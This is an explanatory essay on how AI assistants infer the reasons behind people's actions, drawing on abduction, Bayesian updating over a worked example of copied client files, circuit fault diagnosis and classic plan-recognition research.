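# How AI assistants explain human behaviour, and how they settle on the wrong explanation

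## What it means to explain behaviour by the best explanation

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that works on a person's behalf. It answers questions, drafts letters, sorts files and increasingly acts through the person's own accounts. Much of its input is behaviour with no stated reason, such as someone cancelling a meeting, opening a contract at midnight or asking the same question twice. What the assistant should do next often depends on the reason, so it guesses what the reason is.

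Philosophers call this sort of guess abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis from the observations it would explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Tim and Harry, who fell out badly and stopped being friends. Somebody now reports that they are jogging together. The natural conclusion is that they have made up, but the evidence doesn't prove it. They might be former business partners who still have money to sort out and chose to do it during their daily run.

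In a deduction, by contrast, the premises guarantee the conclusion. If all As are Bs and this is an A, then it is a B. Induction, in the encyclopedia's narrow sense, rests purely on frequencies and gives no guarantee. If 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is one of them, she probably speaks both. The conclusion that Tim and Harry have reconciled rests on how well it would explain the jogging, since nobody keeps statistics on estranged friends who jog together. New information can undo that conclusion even when every earlier premise is still true, which never happens with a valid deduction. Once the listener hears about the shared business, reconciliation is no longer the obvious explanation.

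### Proposing an explanation and choosing one

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the word, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* sets out his schema, which runs roughly like this:

- Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
- If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
- So there is some reason to suspect A.

The conclusion is deliberately weak because Peirce placed abduction at the stage of inquiry where people form hypotheses, and left the testing to deduction and induction. Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that A already appears in the second line, so anyone who uses the schema must have thought of A beforehand. The schema therefore gives a reason to take A seriously but does not produce it.

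Gilbert Harman's 1965 paper introduced the term "inference to the best explanation" for inferring that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would. Several hypotheses could usually explain the same evidence, so Harman required the reasoner to reject the rivals first. His only guidance on how to do that was to prefer hypotheses that are simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc, and that explain more. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a chapter on how scientists interpret experiments, adds a caution that also applies to assistants. Harman was describing when such an inference is warranted, but whether a particular reasoner considered any rivals is an empirical question. For example, a beachcomber who sees footprints and concludes that somebody walked by may have considered none.

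*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, splits the process into generating candidate explanations and selecting among them. Some results in the field suggest that abduction is the easiest kind of reasoning for models, and others that models struggle with it. The survey traces some of these contradictions to studies that tested different things under the same name. The split describes a task and need not match anything inside a model. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) goes further and argues that the output of language models only looks like abduction, though this dispute matters little to a user who receives a wrong explanation.

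People can fail to think of the right explanation yet accept it when they are told. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed 102 volunteers a 32-second video of two people whose pens pulled on a knotted rubber band over a whiteboard. The person on the left had one instruction, to keep the knot above a dot, and so had to counter every move the other made, which left a wandering pen trail. No viewer could say what the instruction was. Many inferred nonexistent goals, such as drawing a kangaroo boxing with another kangaroo. After the researchers supplied the true answer and replayed the video, 75% rated its likelihood 4 or 5 out of 5. Some of that may be deference, since the researchers put forward only one answer. In an online version, 13% of 203 new viewers found the goal, but telling viewers to watch the knot barely helped, as 5 of 40 were right, compared with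 4 of 39 who watched the pen.

### Goals, plans, motives and the user model

A goal is what a person is trying to bring about, a plan is the series of actions meant to achieve it, and a motive is the reason for having the goal. Someone whose goal is to finish a report by Monday may plan to take files home, and the motive might be pride in the work or fear of the boss. Computer scientists use the term "plan recognition" for inferring a plan from observed actions, and "goal recognition" for inferring only the goal. An assistant's user model is what it takes to be true of the person, including their goals, traits and preferences.

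An explanation of behaviour should also include the person's beliefs. *BASIS* (2026), a test of whether assistants grasp what users believe, includes a user who sees only an error message about a missing software module. Doing exactly what this user asks fits the user's belief about the problem but leaves the error in place. Making sense of the request requires knowing both what the user wants and what the user has got wrong.

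One action can serve many goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or finished an errand such as posting a letter, or she may just be moving erratically towards the place she was always heading for. Planning means choosing actions to reach a goal. Explaining her behaviour means inferring the goal from her actions, and many goals lead to the same few steps. Even when the outcome is known, the aim can be unclear. *Intention Concepts and Brain-Machine Interfacing* recounts Jeremy Bentham's discussion of how Walter Tyrrel killed King William II with an arrow on a hunt. Tyrrel may have aimed at a stag and thought the king safe, or aimed at the stag knowing he might well hit the king, or aimed at the king. Context rules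 out some explanations, but *IntPro* (2026), a paper on inferring users' intents, notes that it may still leave more than one.

### A worked example: the copied files

Suppose an AI assistant at a consulting firm sees a user copy client files to a private drive on a Friday afternoon. The assistant considers three explanations. The user might want to work over the weekend, might be backing up files before a laptop swap, or might be about to leave the firm and take its clients. A fourth category covers any other explanation.

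Bayes' rule turns such a list into probabilities. Each candidate needs a prior, which is how probable it was before the evidence, and a likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the candidate were true. Multiplying the two and dividing by the sum of all the products gives the posterior, the probability after the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

People seem to infer each other's intentions from both the movement they see and what they already expected, as *What Are They Up To?* (Chambon, Domenech and colleagues, 2011) describes. The calculation below uses invented numbers.

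| Candidate explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the copying | Product | Posterior | Likelihood of a laptop order | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend work | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 37.5% | 0.05 | 6.6% |
| Backup before a laptop swap | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 31.25% | 0.80 | 87.9% |
| Leaving with the clients | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 25% | 0.05 | 4.4% |
| Anything else | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 6.25% | 0.05 | 1.1% |

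Leaving fits the copying best. It would explain the client files, the private drive and the timing, and the copying is eight times as probable if the person is leaving as it is if they are working over the weekend. Weekend work is still the most probable explanation, because its prior is twelve times as high. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Lipton (2000) calls the explanation that would give the most understanding if it were true the loveliest, and the one most probably true the likeliest. He thought scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. In this case, relying on loveliness would lead to an accusation that is wrong three times out of four.

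The most likely explanation, weekend work, isn't safe either, because at 37.5% it is more likely false than true. Lipton's fuller wording of the rule allows an inference to the best available explanation only when that explanation is good enough. If "good enough" means better than even odds, the assistant should infer nothing yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers still lack a criterion for "good enough".

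Bas van Fraassen argued that a satisfying explanation should not earn extra credit beyond what Bayes' rule gives it, because anyone who adds this credit can end up accepting a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Igor Douven and others reply that adding it may, on average, assign a high probability to the truth sooner, which could be worth the risk. Lipton more modestly proposed letting explanatory considerations help set the priors and likelihoods while leaving Bayes' rule unchanged. Lipton's version seems preferable for an assistant, because reaching high confidence sooner helps only when the true explanation is among those being considered, and extra credit for the explanation "leaving" would push in the wrong direction here.

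Now the assistant learns that a replacement laptop is on order for this user. Such an order is quite probable if the user is preparing for a swap (0.80) and improbable otherwise (0.05). Assuming the order and the copying are independent given the explanation, multiplying again raises the probability of the backup explanation from 31.25% to about 88%.

### Where the inference goes wrong

The jump to 88% depends on backup still being on the list. Suppose the assistant had removed it on Friday. The probabilities of the remaining explanations would rescale to about 55% for weekend work, 36% for leaving and 9% for anything else. The laptop order has the same likelihood, 0.05, under all three, so this decisive evidence would not change their probabilities. The only sign of the mistake would be that the order was 5% probable under the shortened list, compared with 28% under the full one. An assistant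 that tracked such surprises could notice that something was wrong, but would not know which explanation to restore. The assistant's mistake is premature commitment, settling on one explanation while the evidence still fits several. Formal methods for diagnosing faulty machines guard against it by keeping several candidates as evidence comes in.

A missing hypothesis does the same damage, except that the true explanation was never on the list. Van Fraassen calls the result "the best of a bad lot". Adding a catch-all such as "anything else" completes the list, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a catch-all predicts nothing in particular, so its likelihood is close to a guess. Suppose the client had asked for a copy on a drive, an explanation with a prior of 0.02 and a likelihood of 0.90. The product is 0.018, so the table's 0.01 for all unlisted explanations combined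 is too low, but nobody would notice until they had thought of the client.

An assistant can recover more easily from a wrong prior. If it ranks explanations by fit alone, it behaves as if all four had the same prior, and leaving becomes the most probable at 56%. Training text might well push a model toward overrating that explanation, since departing employees who steal client lists make better stories than people who back up a laptop. People make related errors. In experiments by Tania Lombrozo that the encyclopedia cites, they sometimes grossly overrated the probability of simpler explanations. But even from equal priors, learning of the laptop order raises the probability of backup to 89%. The danger lies more in what happens before that evidence turns up, and in the assistant recording "planning to leave" in its user model on Friday, then using that guess as its prior on Monday.

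The likelihoods hide an assumption of their own. Someone with weekend work to do could also log in remotely, so the 0.10 in the table is a judgement about how often such a person takes the clumsier route. This is the rationality assumption: how reliably people choose actions that serve their goals. Baker and colleagues express it with a number, β, in a rule on which the probability of an action grows with its value for the goal:

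P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

At β = 0 people act at random, so their actions give no evidence about their goals, while at a high β they nearly always do what serves them best. If the only choice under each goal in the example is whether to copy, doubling β squares the odds of copying under each goal. The likelihood of copying drops from 0.10 to about 0.012 for weekend work and rises to 0.94 for leaving. The probability that the user's goal is weekend work then falls from 37.5% to 7%, and the probability of leaving rises to 45%, just behind backup at 48%. The user's behaviour is the same in both cases, and the probabilities shift only because the assistant assumes that people are more efficient than they are.

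An assistant cannot learn the right β from behaviour alone, however long it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Any pattern of behaviour can be split in more than one way into what the person wants and how the person plans, and a preference for simple accounts does not pick out the true split. For example, a careless person who wants to work at the weekend can produce the same log as a careful person who doesn't. The problem is worst when the assistant has only logs. A user's stated reason adds evidence, but the assistant has to make assumptions about the user's candour to interpret it. A single fixed β also treats every departure from the ideal as random noise, a weakness that *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes for systems that learn from people's choices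 between model outputs. A user who always avoids remote login because it once lost a day's work is acting consistently and for a reason, not randomly.

The last error is failing to revise. Backup is still on the list and the laptop order has arrived, but the assistant keeps saying "weekend work". *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) found that models behaved in roughly this way when they received evidence in stages. Sticking to a conclusion is not always a mistake, because a reasoner with good grounds for a strong prior should revise slowly. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) measured how well a Bayesian model learned how altruistic another party was from that party's choices. When the choices were more erratic, the correlation between true and inferred altruism fell from about 0.93–0.95 to 0.80–0.83. Even a predictor that started out confident reached about 0.80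 with the most erratic choosers, so a confident start need not stop a reasoner from learning, provided it updates.

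## Theory from fault diagnosis

A computer cannot pick the best explanation until somebody defines "explanation" and "best". AI researchers worked on both definitions in the 1980s because they wanted programs that could find the broken part in a machine or the disease behind a patient's symptoms. Machines suited this work well because an engineer has the design, knows the correct output, and can open the machine afterwards to check the diagnosis.

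### From a wrong output to a list of diagnoses

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) starts with a list of a device's components, a description of how the device behaves when they all work, and an observation of what it actually does. If the observation contradicts the assumption that every component works, at least one is faulty. A diagnosis is a set of components such that assuming they are faulty and the rest work removes the contradiction. Reiter's principle of parsimony requires every component in the set to be necessary, so treating any one of them as working would bring the contradiction back. The method requires knowing how components behave when they work, but not how often they fail or what they do when they fail.

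The standard example in fault diagnosis is a small circuit in which three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) feed two adders (A1 and A2). The five inputs are 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3, wired so that each multiplier should multiply 3 by 2 and output 6. A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. A2 does, but A1 outputs 10.

A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working. One conflict set follows from A1's reading of 10. If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, A1 would show 12, so {A1, M1, M2} contains a fault. The other depends on A2's reading of 12, even though that reading is correct. If M1 and A1 work, M1 sends 6, and A1 can show 10 only if M2 sends 4. If M3 and A2 also work, A2 must then show 4 + 6 = 10. It shows 12, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} contains a fault.

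Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the sets that include at least one member of every conflict and would no longer do so if any member were removed. We can find them by trying each member of the first conflict, {A1, M1, M2}. A fault in A1 alone is consistent with every reading, so {A1} is a diagnosis. So is {M1}, with M1 sending 4. A fault in M2 alone leaves the second conflict, {A1, A2, M1, M3}, unresolved, so a member of that set must be faulty too. A1 and M1 are each sufficient without M2, which leaves {M2, A2} and {M2, M3}. M2 sends 4 in both cases, while A2 adds wrongly in the first and M3 sends 8 in the second.

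A further reading can overturn all four diagnoses. Under each of them, M2 should output either 6 or 4. If a probe shows 5, all four are ruled out and replaced by four triple faults, such as {M1, M2, M3}, each of which adds one or more faulty parts to an earlier diagnosis. The program can recover in this way because it still has the circuit's description and the full list of parts. An assistant that has kept only its conclusion about a user has no comparable information from which to work out a new explanation.

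### Choosing the next measurement

Logic alone cannot rank the four diagnoses. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) added probabilities in a program called the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE). Suppose each part has a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. A particular single fault then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99⁴, and a particular double fault 0.01² × 0.99³. The ratio is 0.99 / 0.01, so each single fault is 99 times as probable as each double fault. The readings don't change this ratio if they are treated as equally likely under every set of faults that fits them. De Kleer and Williams report that, in their experience, this simplification rarely affects how many measurements a diagnosis takes.

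| Diagnosis | M1 sends | M2 sends | M3 sends | Probability after both readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A1} | 6 | 6 | 6 | 47.8% |
| {M1} | 4 | 6 | 6 | 47.8% |
| {M2, A2} | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0.5% |
| {M2, M3} | 6 | 4 | 8 | 0.5% |

Combinations with a fault to spare, such as A1 and M1 both failing, share the remaining 3.4%.

A1 and M1 are equally likely to be the fault. A technician who picked one would be wrong slightly more than half the time, so it is better to measure something first. Probing M2 or M3 would help little, because both leading diagnoses predict a 6 there. Probing M1 would separate them, because it outputs 6 if A1 is the fault and 4 if M1 is.

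GDE makes this choice with a formula for entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the candidates:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is high when many candidates are about equally probable and near zero when one is far more probable than the rest. For each possible measurement, GDE calculates the entropy each result would leave, weights it by the probability of that result, and adds up the weighted values. It then picks the measurement with the lowest total. The program reports this as a score, where 1 means the measurement gives no information and 0 is ideal. Probing M1 scores 0.28, M2 0.94 and M3 0.97. GDE looks only one measurement ahead because finding the best sequence of measurements would take far too long.

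De Kleer and Williams then follow a case where this sensible policy nearly fails. M1 reads 6, which raises the probability that A1 is faulty to 94.2%. They suggest that diagnosis can stop once a candidate's probability approaches a threshold such as 90%, or a higher one if mistakes would be serious. A technician using 90% would stop here and replace A1, which is working correctly. In this case M2 sends 4 instead of 6 and A2 adds 2 too many, so the two errors cancel at A2's output. Probing M2 reveals the 4, and probing M3 then raises the probability that M2 and A2 are both faulty to 97%. Before those probes, the formula had scored them at 0.90 and 0.94, where lower is better, so they looked hardly worth making.

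The 94.2% was calculated correctly. If the assumptions about faults are right, about one such case in 17 will have another cause. Whether 94.2% is high enough depends on what someone does with the diagnosis, because replacing a working adder is a much smaller mistake than accusing an innocent employee.

### When fewer causes make a better explanation

Single-fault explanations tend to be more probable in the circuit because all its parts are equally reliable and seldom fail. *Plausibility of Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Peng and Reggia, 1986) examines when preferring simple explanations leads to the most probable one. Its theory, parsimonious covering, links disorders to the symptoms they can cause. A set of disorders covers the symptoms if it contains a possible cause for each. One can then prefer the cover with the fewest disorders, or accept any cover in which removing a disorder would leave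 some symptom without a possible cause, as Reiter's definition does.

To compare these rules, Peng and Reggia gave each disorder a prior p and each link a causal strength, meaning how often the disorder produces the symptom when it is present. The score of a set is the product of three quantities:

- the probability that the set would cause the symptoms the patient has
- the probability that it would not cause the symptoms the patient lacks
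- the prior odds, p / (1 − p), of every disorder in the set

In their example, a patient has two symptoms. A rare disorder, with a prior of 1%, could cause both but seldom causes either. Two common disorders, with priors of 10% and 20%, each cause a different one of the symptoms nine times out of ten.

| Explanation | Symptoms present | Symptoms absent | Prior odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
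| The rare disorder | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| Both common disorders | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.028 | 0.013 |

The rule of fewest causes favours the rare disorder, although the pair is about 300 times as probable. A person makes the same mistake by attributing a colleague's late replies and missed lunch to one dramatic secret when a busy week and a cold would explain both.

Preferring the fewest causes is reasonable if the disorders are all rare, about equally common, and usually produce their symptoms. Peng and Reggia point out that in medicine, prior probabilities and causal strengths vary by factors of up to a million. It is safer to accept any set of disorders that explains all the symptoms and would no longer do so if one were removed. This keeps a pair of common disorders under consideration even when a single disorder would also explain the symptoms. But this rule can still miss the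 most probable explanation, because that explanation may include an extra common disorder that strongly causes a symptom the others explain only weakly. Both rules greatly reduce the search, but their accuracy depends on how common the disorders are and how strongly they cause their symptoms, which somebody has to check.

### Why systems discard candidates

Keeping every explanation open would avoid some of these mistakes, but the number of explanations grows too fast. Five components allow 32 combinations of working and broken parts. Even a narrow medical problem may involve 50 disorders, which allow about a million billion combinations. Requiring a cover reduces the number of diagnoses. But Siddiqi and Huang, who study how to choose measurements in circuits, note that the number can still grow exponentially with the number of parts, and that only one diagnosis matches the actual faults.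 Elpida Keravnou, reviewing a 1990 book by Peng and Reggia, observed that the version of their theory without probabilities may offer 20 or more equally plausible explanations. A doctor could not accept that if each called for a different treatment.

*Abductive and Default Reasoning* (Selman and Levesque, 1990) shows that a program can generate some non-trivial explanations quickly, but that deciding whether any explanation includes a given hypothesis is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. So even when an assistant can easily produce an explanation that fits a user's behaviour, it can be hard to establish whether the user's innocent reason could be part of one.

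How hard the problem is depends on the language used to describe the causes. *Propositional Abduction Is Almost Always Hard* sorts the possible languages into three classes. Abduction is tractable in one narrow class, NP-complete in another, and believed to be harder still in the third. Schmidt and colleagues (2025) showed in *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* that deciding whether two sufficiently different explanations exist is NP-hard even when every rule has the form "x implies y". No procedure can solve every case of Reiter's general problem, because none can decide whether an arbitrary set of sentences in first-order logic is consistent.

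These are worst-case results, and real devices are often easier to diagnose. De Kleer and Williams found that one, two or three faults usually explain the symptoms, so the work tends to grow with the square or cube of the number of possible faults. Their program still has to limit its search, so it looks for the most probable candidates first and stops when the probability falls below a set fraction of the top candidate's. Reiter's procedure finds the diagnoses with the fewest faults first and can stop at a chosen number of faults.

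An engineer diagnosing a circuit can discover from a later measurement that too many candidates were discarded. Suppose the engineer considers only single faults and then finds that M2 sends 4. M2 would send 6 if either A1 or M1 were the only fault, so no candidate remains, and the engineer knows to look at double faults. Evidence about people rarely contradicts an explanation outright. In the example of the copied files, the laptop order was improbable under every remaining explanation but contradicted none of them.

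### The best of a bad lot

Pruning removes explanations that somebody could have listed, but van Fraassen's 1989 objection is about explanations that nobody has thought of. He argued that believing a hypothesis means considering it more likely true than false. Believing the best explanation in a set therefore requires already believing that the set more likely than not contains the truth, and comparing the explanations with each other does not establish that. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997), Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, stress that the argument assumes only that the truth may lie outside the set. They do not claim that it probably does.

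In the circuit, GDE's 94.2% for A1 holds only if the true fault is on the list. If the chance of that were 80%, the probability that A1 is faulty would be 0.80 × 0.942, or about 75%. If the chance were 50%, the probability would be about 47%, so A1 would more likely be sound than faulty, though it would still rank first by a wide margin.

Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, restates the objection as two premises: scientists can reliably rank the theories they have, and they have no reason to think that the true theory is among them. Believing the top-ranked theory would then be like betting on Jones to win at the Olympics because he is the fastest miler in Britain. Lipton tries to show that anyone who accepts the first premise must reject the second.

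One of his arguments is that scientists can compare a theory with its own negation. One of the two must be true, so they can't have overlooked a third possibility. Dellsén (2017), in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, answers with the case of someone who comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. A break-in explains all this, while "There was no break-in" explains none of it. The break-in therefore automatically ranks higher, as would any other explanation compared with its own negation. A Bayesian can still assign the negation a likelihood, but that again requires guesswork about the catch-all. Dellsén's answer seems right, at least when scientists rank theories by explanatory merit.

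Lipton's other argument is stronger. Scientists rank new theories using theories they already accept. If the accepted theories were badly wrong, the rankings would be wrong too, so reliable ranking implies that the accepted theories are mostly near the truth. Those theories were themselves ranked above their rivals earlier, so the truth must have been among the candidates quite often.

This argument is somewhat convincing for science over the long run, but much less so for a single case. Reiter acknowledged that his theory cannot handle bridge faults, which are accidental connections between wires, because it needs a fixed list of the parts that might fail. An engineer could know exactly how adders and multipliers work and rank every listed fault correctly, but still miss the real cause because it is a stray blob of solder, which isn't on the list. De Kleer and Williams allow the engineer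 to include "no short circuits" among the assumptions under test, but someone has to think of including it. An assistant is in a weaker position than Lipton's scientists if its background beliefs about a user are its own unchecked earlier guesses.

Other philosophers defend the inference in more limited ways. Schupbach (2013), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, argues that poor inputs are not a fault in the form of inference, and that the objection would count equally against any other form. That is a fair defence of the rule, but someone is still responsible for the list of candidate explanations. Valeriano Iranzo finds Lipton's replies unsuccessful but sees no reason to believe that a better explanation usually lies outside the available ones. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations of Inference to the Best Explanation*, would allow the inference only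 late in an inquiry, when the reasoner has justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations.

Davey's condition seems the most useful for an assistant. It incorporates van Fraassen's point that ranking alone cannot justify belief, and it allows for Lipton's point that people sometimes have good grounds for trusting their list. An engineer who has tested for shorts has such grounds, but an assistant that has just seen a new user's first puzzling action probably doesn't.

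### What does not carry over to people

An output of 10 counts as a discrepancy only because the circuit has a blueprint to compare it with. There is no such specification of what an employee should do on a Friday afternoon, so copying files is not a discrepancy in the same sense. Medicine also lacks such precise models, and de Kleer and Williams describe the consequence. GDE can calculate from the design how probable a reading is under each fault, but a doctor has to estimate these probabilities from experience. By one count, ten hypotheses and five yes-or-no tests require 2,420 estimates. Explanations of human behaviour have to rely on an assumption about rationality instead of a blueprint, and that assumption is a much looser guide.

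Human behaviour also has no agreed parts list. Peng and Reggia assume that every symptom has a cause among the listed disorders. Kwisthout notes in *Most Inforbable Explanations* that in formal models the modeller usually selects the candidate explanations beforehand. This is workable for adder circuits, but listing the possible reasons for a person's behaviour may be most of the problem, and the reason that matters may be particular to one client or one family.

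Motives also combine in ways that faults seldom do. Someone may copy files both to work at the weekend and to have a backup, so the single motive that parsimony favours may be true but incomplete. These two aims support each other, whereas GDE and parsimonious covering both assume that causes arise independently. The case for parsimony also depends on causes being rare. In Peng and Reggia's formula, adding a disorder that explains nothing lowers the score as long as its prior is below 50%. Many motives are more common than that. If 60% of employees want to impress their manager, the prior odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and adding that motive can raise an explanation's score even if it explains nothing the person did.

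Finally, De Kleer and Williams assume that taking a reading does not affect the device and that a measured value stays the same. The nearest equivalent with a person is asking a question, but a question can change what it is meant to measure. If an assistant asks an employee whether they are planning to leave, the employee learns that it suspects them, and may become guarded or start thinking about leaving. The answer may also fail to distinguish between the explanations, since someone working at the weekend and someone taking the client list could both say "weekend work". By GDE's formula, a question provides no information if it would get the same answer under every explanation.

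## Theory from plan recognition

People don't come with blueprints, so researchers who wanted computers to explain human actions supplied descriptions of how people usually get things done. One of the first programs to use such descriptions, BELIEVER, followed experiments that Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson published in 1978. Volunteers received a description of someone's actions and said, at intervals, what they thought the person was trying to do. *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue* (Blaylock, 2001) recounts that the volunteers reported a single explanation even when the actions fitted many. When they lacked details, they kept the explanation vague, as in "John is getting something to eat", and when a later action contradicted it, they proposed another. They may have considered alternatives without mentioning them. Most later programs instead listed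 many explanations and eliminated them as evidence came in.

### Plan libraries

Henry Kautz and James Allen gave plan recognition its standard formulation in 1986. Their theory uses a plan library, which lists goals and the steps that achieve each one, to find the smallest set of top-level plans that accounts for every observed action.

*A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999) uses an imaginary space station as an example. Opening access panel 1 and starting generator B are steps in two plans, generating more power and generating more oxygen. Under Kautz and Allen's theory, an observer who sees both steps concludes only that the astronaut wants more power or more oxygen, which avoids committing to either too early. If the astronaut then checks the temperature, no single plan covers all three actions, so the observer adds a second plan, raising the temperature.

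This is the covering idea from medical diagnosis, with plans in place of disorders, and it too ignores how common each explanation is. If the crew needs extra power every week and extra oxygen once a year, the theory still ranks the two explanations equally. It also assumes that the plan library is complete, so it cannot represent an astronaut who is testing the generator for a reason missing from the library.

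Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman argued in 1993 that plan recognition should use Bayes' rule instead, and Microsoft's Lumière project later applied this approach to office software. When hypotheses are equally likely, Bayes' rule still favours explanations that need fewer of them. When some hypotheses are more likely than others, their prior probabilities also affect the result. If astronauts want power ten times as often as oxygen, and both plans always include the two observed steps, the probability that an astronaut who takes those steps wants power is 10/11, or about 91%.

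In *Weighted Abduction For Plan Ascription*, Appelt and Pollack (1992) compared explanations by weighting the inferences behind them, and argued that this suits reasoning about mental states. Hobbs and Stickel had built a related system that gives each assumption a cost and searches for the explanation with the lowest total cost. Kautz later noted that nobody had worked out how to generate the costs automatically or found a theoretical basis for combining them. Probability offers a basis for combining them if the assumptions are independent and each one's cost is the negative logarithm of its probability. Adding costs is then the same as multiplying probabilities, so the set of assumptions with the lowest total cost is also the most probable. Without an interpretation like this, the numbers behind a ranking are hard to check.

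Such numbers can easily decide the result. *Logic-based Plan Recognition for Intelligent Help Systems* (Bauer and Paul, 1993) describes an email help program that tries to work out whether a user who opens a message plans to store it or delete it. The program starts with a slight preference for storing. A rule then assigns reading a strength of 0.7 as support for "read and store" and 0.3 as support for "read and delete". After this one command, the program gives storing 0.72 and deleting 0.28, and it would choose storing if it had to choose. But both plans begin with reading the message, so seeing the user read it doesn't help tell them apart. The 0.72 comes from the designers' prior beliefs about users, although it looks like a conclusion from behaviour.

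### Actions that have not happened

Goldman and his two colleagues based their 1999 model on how people carry out plans. In the model, a person adopts one or more plans, which make certain actions available. The person picks one of these pending actions, and completing it may make others available. The recogniser works backwards from the observed actions to the plans that could have produced them. In the version they describe, every pending action is equally likely to come next.

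Because the model follows events through time, it can use what a person has not done as evidence. Suppose the astronaut has opened the panel and started the generator, the two goals are equally probable, and exactly one unrelated chore is always waiting. Making oxygen requires one more step, starting the oxygen generator, while making power requires none. The next action must therefore be the chore if the goal is power, but has only an even chance of being the chore if the goal is oxygen. Each chore the astronaut does doubles the odds that the goal is power, so after three chores the probability of power is 8/9, or 89%.

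The same reasoning could help with the copied files from the worked example. Someone planning to leave and take the firm's clients would probably do other things too, such as exporting a contact list, so each day without an export makes that explanation less likely. But this works only if the assistant would have seen the export. Goldman and colleagues make this distinction between an action that has not occurred and one that the system failed to notice.

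Their model also accounts for how circumstances change what people are likely to want. Preparations for a spacewalk make it more likely that the crew needs power, and a drop in oxygen makes the oxygen plan more likely. A person can also pursue several plans at once, or do something for its own sake. For example, control-room operators sometimes glance at a temperature reading because they have nothing else to do. A recogniser that assumes every action serves a larger purpose would wrongly attribute one to that glance.

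Goldman and his colleagues also used Judea Pearl's theory of interventions to separate the effects of the system's own actions from the person's choices. If an assistant guesses that the astronaut wants oxygen and starts the oxygen generator itself, the running generator is no evidence that the guess was right. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a commercial version of this mistake, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. These features made the 1999 model more realistic, but it was a formal account with a small test program, and its designers did not claim to have an efficient way to run it.

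### Watching people and listening to them

In 1981, Cohen, Perrault and Allen distinguished keyhole recognition from intended recognition. In keyhole recognition, the person doesn't know or doesn't care that they are being observed. In intended recognition, the person wants the observer to work out their plan, as speakers normally want their listeners to.

Conversation depends heavily on intended recognition. Blaylock imagines someone asking a robot, "Do you have a watch?" A person who has just glanced at a bare wrist wants to know the time. A person arguing about what watches robots wear wants to know the make. A person trapped in a burning room, building an escape device from duct tape and a pencil, wants only a yes or no. Allen found a similar case in transcripts from a Toronto railway station. A passenger asked when the Montreal train left, and the clerk gave both the time and the gate,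 presumably because anyone who asks that wants to board the train.

When a speaker wants to be understood, the listener can use ambiguity as evidence of what they meant. Allen's program lowered the rating of an interpretation that led to several incompatible goals, since the speaker should have realised that the listener couldn't tell which one they meant. In *Incorporating Default Inferences into Plan Recognition* (1990), Carberry added that a speaker may rely on the listener to assume the usual goal. Someone who asks how late a supermarket is open probably wants to buy groceries, although they might want to cash a cheque. If the unusual purpose mattered to the answer, a cooperative speaker would probably mention it.

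None of this applies to a person who isn't addressing anybody. The employee copying files on Friday wasn't trying to tell the assistant anything, and didn't leave out an unusual reason because they expected the assistant to assume the usual one. Modern assistants receive both typed requests and activity logs, and some research systems, such as CLIPS, combine instructions with observed actions. An assistant that interprets a log as a message will infer hints that the person didn't intend.

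Some people also try to hide their plans. Blaylock notes that researchers had barely studied this case. Hiding a plan limits what an assistant can infer from missing actions, because a careful thief, for example, would avoid actions that would reveal the plan.

### Putting off a conclusion

Carberry's system advised students, and it had to infer what degree a student was working towards without accepting an answer on too little evidence. She gave each possible goal a plausibility between 0 and 1, defined as 1 minus all the belief committed to hypotheses that exclude it. Plausibility therefore measures how little evidence there is against a goal, so two rival goals can both score 1. In her examples, the program accepts a goal only if its plausibility exceeds 0.9 and no rival's plausibility is within 0.7 of it. Otherwise, it records that the action serves some larger goal and leaves that goal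 unspecified.

| What the program knows | Most plausible goal | Next most plausible | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sue asks about a probability course | Mathematics major, 1.00 | Computer science major, 0.15 | Accept mathematics |
| Sue wants a mathematics major | BA, 1.00 | BS, 0.85 | Wait |
| Al wants to take course EE202 | Electrical engineering major, 1.00 | Computer science major, 0.85 | Wait |
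| Al also asks about course CS321 | Computer science major, 0.99 | Electrical engineering major, 0.06 | Accept computer science |
| Al wants a computer science major | BS, 1.00 | BA, 0.26 | Accept BS |

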